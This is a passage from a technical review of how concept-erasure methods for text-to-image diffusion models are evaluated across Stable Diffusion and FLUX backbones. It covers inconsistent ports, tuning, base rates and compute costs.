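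STEREO also seems to have been undertrained or run with unsuitable settings on SDXL. It was both the most thorough and the most destructive method in Wang and colleagues' tests on SD 1.4, yet on SDXL with ten objects, it left 72% of images recognisable. The larger U-Net alone seems unlikely to explain such a large change.

### Different ports under one name

UCE's results on FLUX show how much a method's measured effect can depend on how it is ported to a new model. In the EraseAnything paper, UCE reduced nudity detections by 71%. Grebe and colleagues, who developed GEM, found that UCE reduced the share of unsafe images by only 7%, from 20.2% to 18.7%.

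The first port severely damaged FLUX, lowering its CLIP score from 30.9 to 24.6. The second changed the score by no more than 0.1 points. Grebe and colleagues followed UCE's official code for FLUX, which edits two layers where text enters the denoiser, one for T5's vectors and one for CLIP's pooled vector. Neither Kumar and colleagues' port nor the one in the double-projections tests edits those two layers.

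The 71% appears in several papers, but they probably all report the same experiment, so their agreement does little to confirm it. The DVE paper states that it copied the figures from the EraseAnything paper, and Kumar and colleagues report identical numbers for detections and FID.

The results for UCE on the Stable Diffusion 3 family are even more confusing. Grebe and colleagues couldn't apply it to SD3.5 Medium because that model combines the CLIP and T5 vectors before the layer they wanted to edit. Kumar and colleagues used UCE to remove most objects from SD3.5, but when Li and colleagues tested CeFlune on SD3, their own port of UCE removed almost nothing.

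ESD's results on FLUX also depend on which weights a port trains. For their ESD port, Grebe and colleagues cite EraseAnything's choice of layers, but they train query and key weights for image tokens as well as text tokens. Their LoRA has about 7.5 million parameters, 0.06% of FLUX's total. Lee and colleagues also cite EraseAnything for their ports of ESD and CA.

These differences may shrink for ESD, because its official training code now supports SD 1.4, SDXL, FLUX.1 and FLUX.2 Klein, according to Tae and colleagues. They used that code unchanged, but had to write their own ports for methods without official support. For example, to port one method that edits the key and value weights to FLUX, they edited the weights for text tokens in the joint blocks and recorded the text features that each layer received while the model ran. Another team could reasonably port the method differently.

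### Settings and the wording of the target

Even with identical code, a small change in training length can turn a failure into a success. Grebe and colleagues used EraseFlow, the method that GEM builds on, to erase the character Stitch from SD3.5 Medium. The recognition rate was still around 77% after 14 epochs of training, but zero after 15. If one team had stopped at 14 epochs and another at 15, they would have disagreed about whether EraseFlow works on SD3.5.

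Grebe and colleagues adjusted the training length for each target. On FLUX, they trained ESD for 100 steps to remove a celebrity, 200 for a fictional character and 500 for nudity. Researchers also adjust settings by target on SD 1.4, where Braun and colleagues used a learning rate ten times as high for celebrities as for nudity. Deng and colleagues generally used the recommended settings for the older methods, which is a natural choice, but for most of these methods the developers chose those settings on SD 1.x.

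More careful tuning doesn't always solve the problem, and it can make the usual scores misleading. DVE's developers tested Safe Latent Diffusion on FLUX and found that nearly all of its official settings had a negligible effect. The strongest official setting reduced detections from 605 to 362. A more aggressive setting left 512, apparently because it corrected parts of the image that were already safe. Further tuning reduced the count to 218 and raised the CLIP score from 30.9 to 31.8, but the images became blurry and full of artefacts.

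The words a developer uses to name the target also matter. Grebe and colleagues first erased "nudity" from FLUX, then repeated the test with the longer target "nudity naked erotic sexual". The share of unsafe images on the 931 sexual prompts in I2P changed with the wording.

| Target given to the method | After ESD (%) | After UCE (%) |
|---|---|---|
| "nudity" | 17.62 | 18.69 |
| "nudity naked erotic sexual" | 19.67 | 14.72 |

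Unaltered FLUX produced unsafe images for 20.2% of these prompts. ESD did slightly better than UCE with the short target, but UCE did clearly better with the long one. Two teams using different targets could therefore rank the methods in opposite orders without either making a mistake.

Tests can also disagree because they use different prompts. Grebe and colleagues used ESD to erase "bloody gore" from FLUX. With simple prompts that contained those exact words, a classifier flagged 4 of 100 images, down from all 100 before the erasure. With a published set of risky prompts about blood, it flagged 73.7% of images, down from 83.9%. ESD also removed Albert Einstein and Angela Merkel almost completely when the prompts named them. On FLUX, ESD seems to work well when the prompt repeats the words used in training and poorly when the prompt describes the same thing in other words.

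This helps explain how ESD can remove a celebrity from FLUX but hardly reduce nudity, even in the same study. It can't explain the ten-object result, since Deng and colleagues also used prompts that named the objects.

### Who runs the older methods

Deng and colleagues wanted to show that AVCE works better than earlier methods, and they ran those earlier methods themselves, as is normal in the field. Such a comparison can be biased without any dishonesty, because researchers naturally spend much more time improving their own method than the others. Grebe and colleagues had the same incentive, although they reported that UCE beat GEM at removing fictional characters.

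The FLUX results are harder to judge because Deng and colleagues don't explain how they ported any of the methods. They cite official code for all eight older methods and say they used it for every baseline. But Grebe and colleagues left out STEREO and Receler because the methods or their existing code did not work on FLUX or SD3. Braun and colleagues tried many settings but couldn't get MACE, Receler or AdvUnlearn to work even on SD 2.1, which is much closer to SD 1.4 than FLUX is.

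Perhaps someone updated the code before Deng and colleagues ran their tests, or they wrote their own ports and cited the original code. If they wrote their own, a poor port would be a plausible reason for results above 75%. They also call the model "Flux 1.0" without saying whether they used dev or schnell. AVCE edits separate cross-attention and self-attention layers, which FLUX doesn't have, so it must have needed its own port.

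Deng and colleagues' "Concept Retrieval Score" has a further problem. To test whether a model still contains a concept, they add noise to a picture of it, have the erased model finish the picture without a prompt, and score how similar the result is to the original. A high score should therefore mean that the model can still reconstruct the concept, but they interpret it as evidence of thorough removal. On SDXL, they report 0.82 for AVCE and 0.14 for ESD.

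Taken literally, this would mean AVCE was the worst method. That's probably wrong, because a classifier's confidence that the finished picture shows the concept is 0.18 for AVCE and 0.85 for ESD. The error is more likely to be in the published definition than in the result. Still, nobody can use the retrieval score to compare models until the researchers clarify what they calculated.

Li and colleagues give more detail about their SD3 tests, listing the five methods they ran from released code (including EraseAnything and HiRM) and the four they adapted themselves (ESD, UCE, SalUn and ConceptPrune). A reader can therefore treat a poor result for UCE with more caution than a poor result for HiRM. The incentive problem remains, since CeFlune is their own method.

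### Base rates

A result after erasure means little without the base rate, which is how often the unaltered model produces the concept. In the DVE tests, unaltered FLUX produced a recognisable gas pump every time but a cassette player only 30% of the time. ESD reduced both rates to 10%, so it removed 90% of the gas pumps and 67% of the cassette players.

In the extreme case, the unaltered model already scores zero for the style being removed. This happened with FLUX and Picasso's style in the DVE tests, so every method got a perfect score. ESD apparently had no effect, since a more lenient measure, whether Picasso was among the style classifier's top five guesses, gave 42% before ESD and 44% after it.

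The comparison of SD 1.4 and FLUX by Braun and colleagues has the opposite problem, since it gives counts after erasure but not before. They used the 931 sexual prompts from I2P and counted exposed body parts with NudeNet. On SD 1.4, NudeNet detected 197 after ESD and 83 after UCE. On FLUX, it detected 275 after ESD and 245 after UCE. Braun and colleagues conclude that erasure is generally less effective on FLUX.

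That doesn't follow from these four numbers. Suppose unaltered SD 1.4 produced 600 detections. ESD would then have removed 67% of them (1 − 197/600), and UCE 86%. The table shows what the same counts would mean for FLUX under three assumptions about how many detections the unaltered model produced.

| Assumed FLUX detections before erasure | Removed by ESD (%) | Removed by UCE (%) |
|---|---|---|
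| 300 | 8 | 18 |
| 840 | 67 | 71 |
| 1,770 | 84 | 86 |

If FLUX started with 300 detections, both methods nearly failed on it. If it started with 840, ESD worked as well on FLUX as on SD 1.4, even though it left 78 more detections. UCE worked equally well on both models if FLUX started with 1,770. The choice of 600 as the starting count for SD 1.4 doesn't affect this comparison much, because only the ratio between the two starting counts matters. ESD did worse on FLUX unless FLUX started with at least 1.4 times as many detections as SD 1.4 (275/197). For UCE, the ratio is almost 3 (245/83).

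Other studies suggest that FLUX started lower than that. Lee and colleagues found that unaltered FLUX produced nudity 0.25 times as often as SD 1.4, while Nguyen and Patel found that it did so 1.06 times as often. Both ratios are below 1.4, so Braun and colleagues are probably right about the direction.

The GEM study, which has several of the same researchers and uses the same 931 prompts, allows a rough estimate of FLUX's starting count. ESD reduced the share of unsafe images by 13% in that study. If it reduced detections by the same proportion, FLUX started with about 315 detections. The other three results, for UCE and for the longer target, give estimates between 265 and 336. So the first row of the table is probably the closest to the truth, and neither method removed much nudity from FLUX. The longer target also fits the methods' ranking, because Braun and colleagues used nearly the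 same four words and UCE did better than ESD.

Borrowing a base rate from another paper is risky because published rates vary widely, even for the same model and benchmark. Nudity rates for unaltered FLUX on I2P include 4.5% from Lee and colleagues, 8.1% from the DVE paper, 20.2% from Grebe and colleagues and 38.6% from Nguyen and Patel. Part of the difference comes from the choice of prompts. The GEM test used 931 prompts, so its 20.2% is 188 images. If the remaining I2P prompts produced no nudity, those 188 images would be only 4.0% of the full set of 4,703. Researchers also disagree on which body parts count as nudity. A base rate is useful only if it comes from the same prompts, detector and settings as the result after erasure.

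### A fair test across backbones

A fair test would start by measuring each concept in the unaltered models. If b is the share of images that show the concept before erasure and a is the share after it, the main result should be the proportion removed,

R = (b − a) / b

reported together with a and b. In the ten-object test, R for ESD is 11% on SDXL and 4% on FLUX, and for AVCE it is 91% and 82%. Where b is close to zero, as for artists' styles on FLUX, the researchers should choose another concept, because R then depends on a handful of images. They should also erase the same number of concepts at once on every backbone, ideally both one and ten.

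Each port needs a description detailed enough for someone else to rebuild it: the exact model version, the layers changed, the target and substitute words, any list of concepts to preserve, and whether the code came from the method's developers. If one codebase covers both models, the researchers can first check that it reproduces the published SD 1.4 results. Every method, including the researchers' own, should get the same number of attempts at finding good settings on the new model. Ideally, each method's developers would also check the port before publication.

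Even then, one setting per method isn't enough, because almost any method can erase more by doing more damage. When Grebe and colleagues raised the strength of GEM's push away from nudity from 0 to 1, the share of unsafe images on FLUX fell from 16.3% to 4.4%, but FID rose from 3.5 to 16.0. They calculated FID between images from the original and erased models, so the unaltered model scores zero and the values aren't comparable with those from most other papers. A fair test would run each method at several strengths and compare the results at equal damage, including damage to related concepts, which FID can miss.

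The GEM study has enough data for one comparison of GEM and ESD at nearly equal FID. At a strength of 0.3, GEM had an FID of 4.13, and ESD had 4.12. GEM removed more of the unsafe images than ESD on the I2P prompts (37% against 13%), but fewer on simple prompts for a naked person (3% against 27%).

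## Why research stays with Stable Diffusion 1.x

Most large comparisons of erasure methods still use SD 1.4, partly because testing fairly on several backbones takes a lot of work. Limited computing power is another reason, but the shortage of working code for newer models seems to matter more. SD 1.x also has advantages as a test model, although it has been less useful as a common benchmark than one might expect.

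### How much research uses SD 1.x

*Comprehensive Evaluation and Analysis for NSFW Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) compares 13 methods for removing unsafe content, all on SD 1.4. Wang and colleagues used the same model for their 13 methods and tried only ESD on anything newer. *eval-unlearn* (Mansi, Raghavan and colleagues, 2026) presents a software library for comparing 12 methods. All use SD 1.4 except Safe Latent Diffusion, which comes with its own safety-tuned variant. The paper leaves support for Stable Diffusion 2 and SDXL to future work.

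Li and colleagues compared CeFlune with 15 older methods on SD 1.4 and 11 on SD3, counting two strengths of Safe Latent Diffusion separately. Only six entries are on both lists. The nine tested only on SD 1.4 include AdvUnlearn, STEREO and RECE, so the comparison can't show whether these methods resist hostile prompts as well on SD3 as on SD 1.4.

These four comparisons aren't a random sample, so they don't show what share of erasure research uses SD 1.x. Li and colleagues' list of earlier methods gives a rough idea. Most of those methods had results or code for SD 1.x, and only a few had either for FLUX or SD3.

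Only some of the benchmarks are tied to Stable Diffusion 1.x. I2P is just a list of prompts, and researchers have run it on models from SD 1.4 to FLUX. Two larger benchmarks, UnlearnCanvas and the Holistic Unlearning Benchmark, are harder to adapt. Mansi and colleagues describe them as fixed packages of data and scripts that cover a narrow range of methods. Adding a method requires changing the core code, and adding a backbone presumably does too.

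### Computing power

Deng and colleagues found that AVCE, run on an A100 GPU, took 6.02 minutes to erase one concept from SD 1.5 and 15.05 minutes to erase one from SDXL. Erasing twenty together took 6.74 and 16.86 minutes. The extra nine or ten minutes is unlikely to deter anyone from using SDXL.

Testing an erasure method takes far more computation than the erasure itself. In their object test, Deng and colleagues generated 500 images for each of ten objects and another 30,000 from COCO captions to check image quality, for a total of 35,000 images per model. Testing nine erasure methods and the unaltered model this way requires 350,000 images. Differential Vector Erasure took 5.5 seconds per image on FLUX.1 dev. At that speed, a single GPU would need about 22 days to generate the images for this one task, not counting any attacks.

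Some older methods are also slow to run. Deng and colleagues tested Forget-It-All, their method for removing weights, mainly on SD 1.5, and measured how long methods took to erase a single concept. UCE took about a minute and ESD seven minutes, but SPM took 21.2 hours and CA 24.7 hours. If CA slowed down on SDXL by the same factor as AVCE, erasing ten objects one at a time would take almost 26 days. Running time can also determine which methods a comparison includes. *Erasing with Precision* (2025) compared 11 methods, all of which had open code and didn't take excessively long to run.

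Memory is a firmer limit. Novello, Fontana and colleagues (2026) ran all the experiments in *A Unified Framework for Diffusion Model Unlearning with f-Divergence* on a single RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card with 24 GB of memory. They could train SD 1.4 with a batch size of 4, but had to reduce it to 1 for SDXL, SD3 and FLUX. For FLUX they chose the smaller Klein model, and they couldn't run their method on Qwen-Image. The first Qwen-Image has 20 billion parameters, which take up about 40 GB at 16-bit precision, and training requires additional memory.

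Better hardware may make researchers more willing to move to newer models. Forget-It-All and AVCE have the same lead researcher. Forget-It-All used an RTX A6000 and ran most of its tests on SD 1.5, while AVCE used 80 GB H100s and ran most of its tests on SDXL. Two papers are too few to establish a pattern.

Researchers with limited computing power may also choose a newer model. Zhang and colleagues, who developed Minimalist, used their limited computing power on FLUX.1 schnell because they thought results on a recent model would have greater implications than results on older, smaller ones. Limited computing power therefore explains why researchers test few backbones, but it only partly explains why they so often choose SD 1.x.

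### Missing code

One reason to test a new method on SD 1.x is that more existing methods are available there for comparison. On SD 1.5, Deng and colleagues compared Forget-It-All with eight other methods at removing ten objects. On SDXL, they compared it only with UCE, because most of the available code, they explained, either doesn't support SDXL's two text encoders or gives very poor results when forced to run.

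On SDXL, Forget-It-All left 3.2% of images recognisable, compared with 12.6% for UCE. But UCE was the only competitor in that test, and beating one older method is much less informative than beating eight, as Forget-It-All did on SD 1.5. The SDXL test also omitted ConceptPrune, the closest competitor on SD 1.5, which left 7.3% of images recognisable there compared with 1.9% for Forget-It-All.

Even UCE's result on SDXL is uncertain. Erasing the same ten objects badly damaged the model in AVCE's tests, with an FID of 37.4, but the FID was only 19.9 in Forget-It-All's tests. AVCE also tested eight older methods on SDXL, all from official code. This is hard to reconcile with Forget-It-All's claim that UCE was the only reliable option, especially as the two papers have the same lead researcher. AVCE may have included ports that Forget-It-All would have rejected as too poor to test.

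Researchers who want more baselines on newer models have to adapt the methods themselves. *Concept Acupuncturist* (2026) describes tests on SDXL-Turbo, a fast version of SDXL that can generate an image in one to four steps. The researchers re-implemented every method they compared, and trained ESD separately for one-step and four-step generation. Another baseline, SAeUron, uses sparse autoencoders, which are networks that separate a model's internal activations into individual features. It attaches them to the cross-attention blocks of SD 1.4's U-Net, and they need retraining for any model with different activations.

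Porting methods to a newer model can easily be a bigger burden than the computation. Wang and colleagues made 64 erased versions of SD 1.4 and generated roughly 800 images from each. At 5.5 seconds per image, one GPU could generate the same number of images on FLUX in just over three days. But Wang and colleagues would also have had to port the other twelve methods, find sensible settings for each, and check whether poor results came from the method or the port. Researchers probably get little credit for this work, because the new method is what makes the paper worth publishing.

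### Comparing results with earlier papers

Researchers have a good reason to use a model that many earlier papers have used. Zhang and colleagues began their tests of double projections on SD 1.4, calling it "the most widely used backbone in prior concept-erasure studies". Deng and colleagues used SD 1.5 for most of Forget-It-All's tests but switched to SD 1.4 for explicit content "to align with prior baselines". For some methods, Li and colleagues could download official erased weights for SD 1.4 instead of running the erasure again.

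Researchers may also expect reviewers to ask for results on SD 1.x. Such results evidently aren't essential, because the International Conference on Machine Learning accepted Minimalist in 2025 with numerical results only for FLUX.1 schnell. In that paper, Zhang and colleagues compared their method only with ones that work on flow-matching transformers, which left four erasure methods and one image-editing method. The conference also accepted Forget-It-All in 2026 with most of its tests on SD 1.x. Reviewers seem willing to accept either choice, although rejected papers would be better evidence of what they demand.

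Nudity results often aren't comparable across papers, even though the papers use the same model. The next table shows how much each method reduced nudity on I2P prompts in three tests, as a percentage of the unaltered model's level. *EraseFlow* (2025) gives the share of prompts that still produced nudity, Deng and colleagues counted body parts, and Novello and colleagues counted images containing nudity. A minus sign means nudity increased.

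| Test | ESD | UCE | MACE | CA | SAFREE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *EraseFlow*, SD 1.4 | 86 | 79 | 93 | – | 77 |
| Deng and colleagues, SD 1.5 | 4 | 72 | 91 | −20 | – |
| Novello and colleagues, SD 1.5 | – | 41 | – | 82 | 74 |

The results for MACE and SAFREE agree well across tests, but ESD reduced nudity by 86% in one test and hardly at all in another. CA removed most of the nudity in one test and increased it in another, on the same version of the model. Some tests count body parts and others count images, but that can't explain gaps this large.

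Tuning is a more likely cause for CA, because Novello and colleagues optimised its settings and used the same ones for their own method. The tests also had different baselines. Unaltered SD 1.4 produced nudity from 93.7% of the prompts in the *EraseFlow* test, while unaltered SD 1.5 did so from 66.9% in Novello and colleagues' test.

A researcher who stays with SD 1.x so that readers can compare a new result with published ones may gain less than expected, because the comparison is sound only if the researcher reruns the older methods under the same conditions. Rerunning them is much easier on SD 1.x because the code already works there.

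### Ready-made prompts and detectors

Researchers testing SD 1.x can use published sets of hostile prompts instead of generating their own. Novello and colleagues used 285 prompts from Ring-A-Bell, which they describe as suited to SD 1.5, and three sets of 1,000 from MMA-Diffusion, meant to get past SD 1.5's safety checker. To test a newer model, a careful researcher would first need to check which prompts still work, or generate new ones.

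The detectors NudeNet and ResNet-50 examine finished images, so they can be used with any image model, as can FID and CLIP score. A researcher who leaves SD 1.x mainly loses model weights with concepts already erased, tested settings and prompts that are known to work.

### A model with more to erase

Erasure results look more impressive when the original model produces a lot of unwanted content. Some developers of later models filtered their training data or suppressed such content before release. A researcher might avoid those models because there is less to remove.

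This doesn't seem to be true of SDXL. Deng and colleagues counted 799 exposed body parts in the images that unaltered SDXL generated from the I2P prompts, and 718 in SD 1.5's. The AVCE team counted 694 for SDXL, so the ranking of the two models may not be reliable, but SDXL clearly still produces plenty of nudity to erase.

Safety methods are harder to test on Stable Diffusion 3 because it generates less of the content they are meant to prevent. Novello and colleagues found nudity in 59 images from SD3 and 95 from SD 1.5, though they may have used different prompts for the two models. Researchers face a similar problem when they test the removal of artists' styles on FLUX.

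Objects don't have this problem, because both SD 1.5 and newer models can draw them. Before erasure, a classifier recognised the ten standard ImageNet objects in 90.3% of SD 1.5's images and 91.5% of SDXL's in the Forget-It-All tests, and in 89.5% of FLUX's in the AVCE tests. Researchers who need a concept that every backbone can draw could test erasure on one of these objects, such as golf balls.

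### What the old model is good for

SD 1.x is well suited to experiments with many variations. Deng and colleagues tried removing weights from six kinds of layer to find the best one for Forget-It-All. After they removed weights from the second feed-forward layer, a classifier still recognised the ten erased objects in 1.9% of images. The figure was 38.9% for the key matrices in cross-attention and 73.4% for the value matrices. They also varied the number of sample images and the rule for protecting weights that many concepts share, and increased the number of erased objects to 50.

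Forget-It-All erases a concept in only about 11 seconds, but each variation still needed its own set of test images, which a small model can generate with less compute. A researcher can use SD 1.x to discard the ideas that don't work and then test the best version on a newer model. Deng and colleagues did roughly this when they applied Forget-It-All to SDXL.

The layers that work best on SD 1.x may work poorly on other models. On FLUX.1 schnell, Minimalist removed little nudity until it also switched off neurons in the normalisation layers. Minimalist chooses neurons differently from Forget-It-All, so the comparison isn't exact, but a developer moving to FLUX would be wise to repeat the search for the right layers.

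The old model also makes it practical to compare many methods under the same conditions. Wang and colleagues compared thirteen methods and found that none combined thorough erasure with good preservation of related concepts. This result would have been much harder to obtain on FLUX. The finding is about SD 1.4, but it is specific enough for researchers to check on other models.

There may be some practical use for the erasures too, since a company can still offer SD 1.x on its own machines.

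### When a result doesn't carry over

Novello and colleagues' work is a good example of what a brief test on a newer model can reveal. Many retraining methods minimise the squared error, E, between the model's prediction for an unwanted prompt and its original prediction for a substitute. Novello and colleagues showed that this loss is one member of a large family, each based on a different way of measuring the distance between two probability distributions. Two of the alternatives are

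Hellinger loss: −exp(−E)

χ² loss: exp(E)

The Hellinger and χ² losses both push the prediction in the same direction as the squared error, but with different strength. The Hellinger loss multiplies the gradient by exp(−E), and the χ² loss multiplies it by exp(E). When E = 2, the Hellinger update is about a seventh as large as the squared-error update, and the χ² update is more than seven times as large. The Hellinger loss therefore makes smaller updates when the two predictions are far apart, which should do less damage to other concepts.

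On SD 1.4, the Hellinger loss generally preserved other concepts better than the squared error did. It also removed more nudity from SD 1.5. The next table shows how many images contained nudity after training with each loss.

| Loss | SD 1.5 | SD3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95 | 59 |
| Squared error | 17 | 50 |
| Hellinger | 9 | 50 |
| χ² | 29 | 48 |

On SD 1.5, the Hellinger loss removed 91% of the nude images and the squared error removed 82%, but on SD3 both removed only 15%. The χ² loss was the weakest of the three on SD 1.5 but led by two images on SD3, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

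Novello and colleagues present the SD3 results as evidence that their framework also works for flow-based models. The training runs on SD3, but it removes very little nudity, and the advantage of the Hellinger loss disappears. They trained SD3 for 250 rounds with a batch size of 1, compared with 800 steps and a batch size of 2 on SD 1.5. They chose the shorter training because it did less damage to other concepts and to image quality. With more memory and more time to find good settings, they might have obtained a much better result with the same mathematics.

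Practical advice based on SD 1.4 can also fail on newer models. *Comprehensive Evaluation and Analysis* recommends run-time methods such as Safe Latent Diffusion to users who want both speed and effective erasure, partly because users can adjust the strength of these methods. Most of Safe Latent Diffusion's official settings have a negligible effect on FLUX, so a user who followed the recommendation there could have almost no protection.

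### Making tests on newer models easier

A shared library could remove much of the repeated work. In Mansi and colleagues' library, each erasure method has a standard interface that takes prompts and returns images. The nine measures then evaluate those images regardless of how the method works. Other researchers can add a method or a measure without changing the core code, and each run saves its full settings.

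This design would suit tests on several backbones, because most of the measures need only prompts and images. The library can also load other models from a file or from the model-sharing site Hugging Face. A developer who has already erased a concept from a newer model may therefore be able to test that model without writing much new code. But users would still have to adapt the twelve built-in methods to newer models. The methods' default settings mostly come from the original papers, so users would also have to retune them for a larger model.

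Mansi and colleagues also publish a leaderboard for nudity erasure. It currently ranks the twelve methods on SD 1.4, which gives developers one more reason to produce results for that model. Separate rankings for SDXL and FLUX would encourage developers to test on those models too, especially if the rankings showed which methods nobody had ported yet.

Testing a method on more backbones helps only if the tests overlap. Novello and colleagues tested theirs on SD 1.4, 1.5, 2.1, SDXL, SD3 and FLUX. They give numerical results for erasing Van Gogh's style on SD 1.4, 2.1 and SD3, and for erasing nudity on SD 1.5 and SD3, but only example images for SDXL and FLUX. Readers therefore can't compare results for any single concept across all six models. Testing two or three backbones with the same concepts, prompts and measures would have been more informative.

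Official ports to newer models would probably help most. The official code for ESD and UCE already supports SDXL and FLUX, which may be why both methods appear so often in tests on newer models. Developers who publish a port can also publish the erased weights and their settings, as some already do for SD 1.4. Other researchers could then check their own copy against a known result before using it as a baseline.
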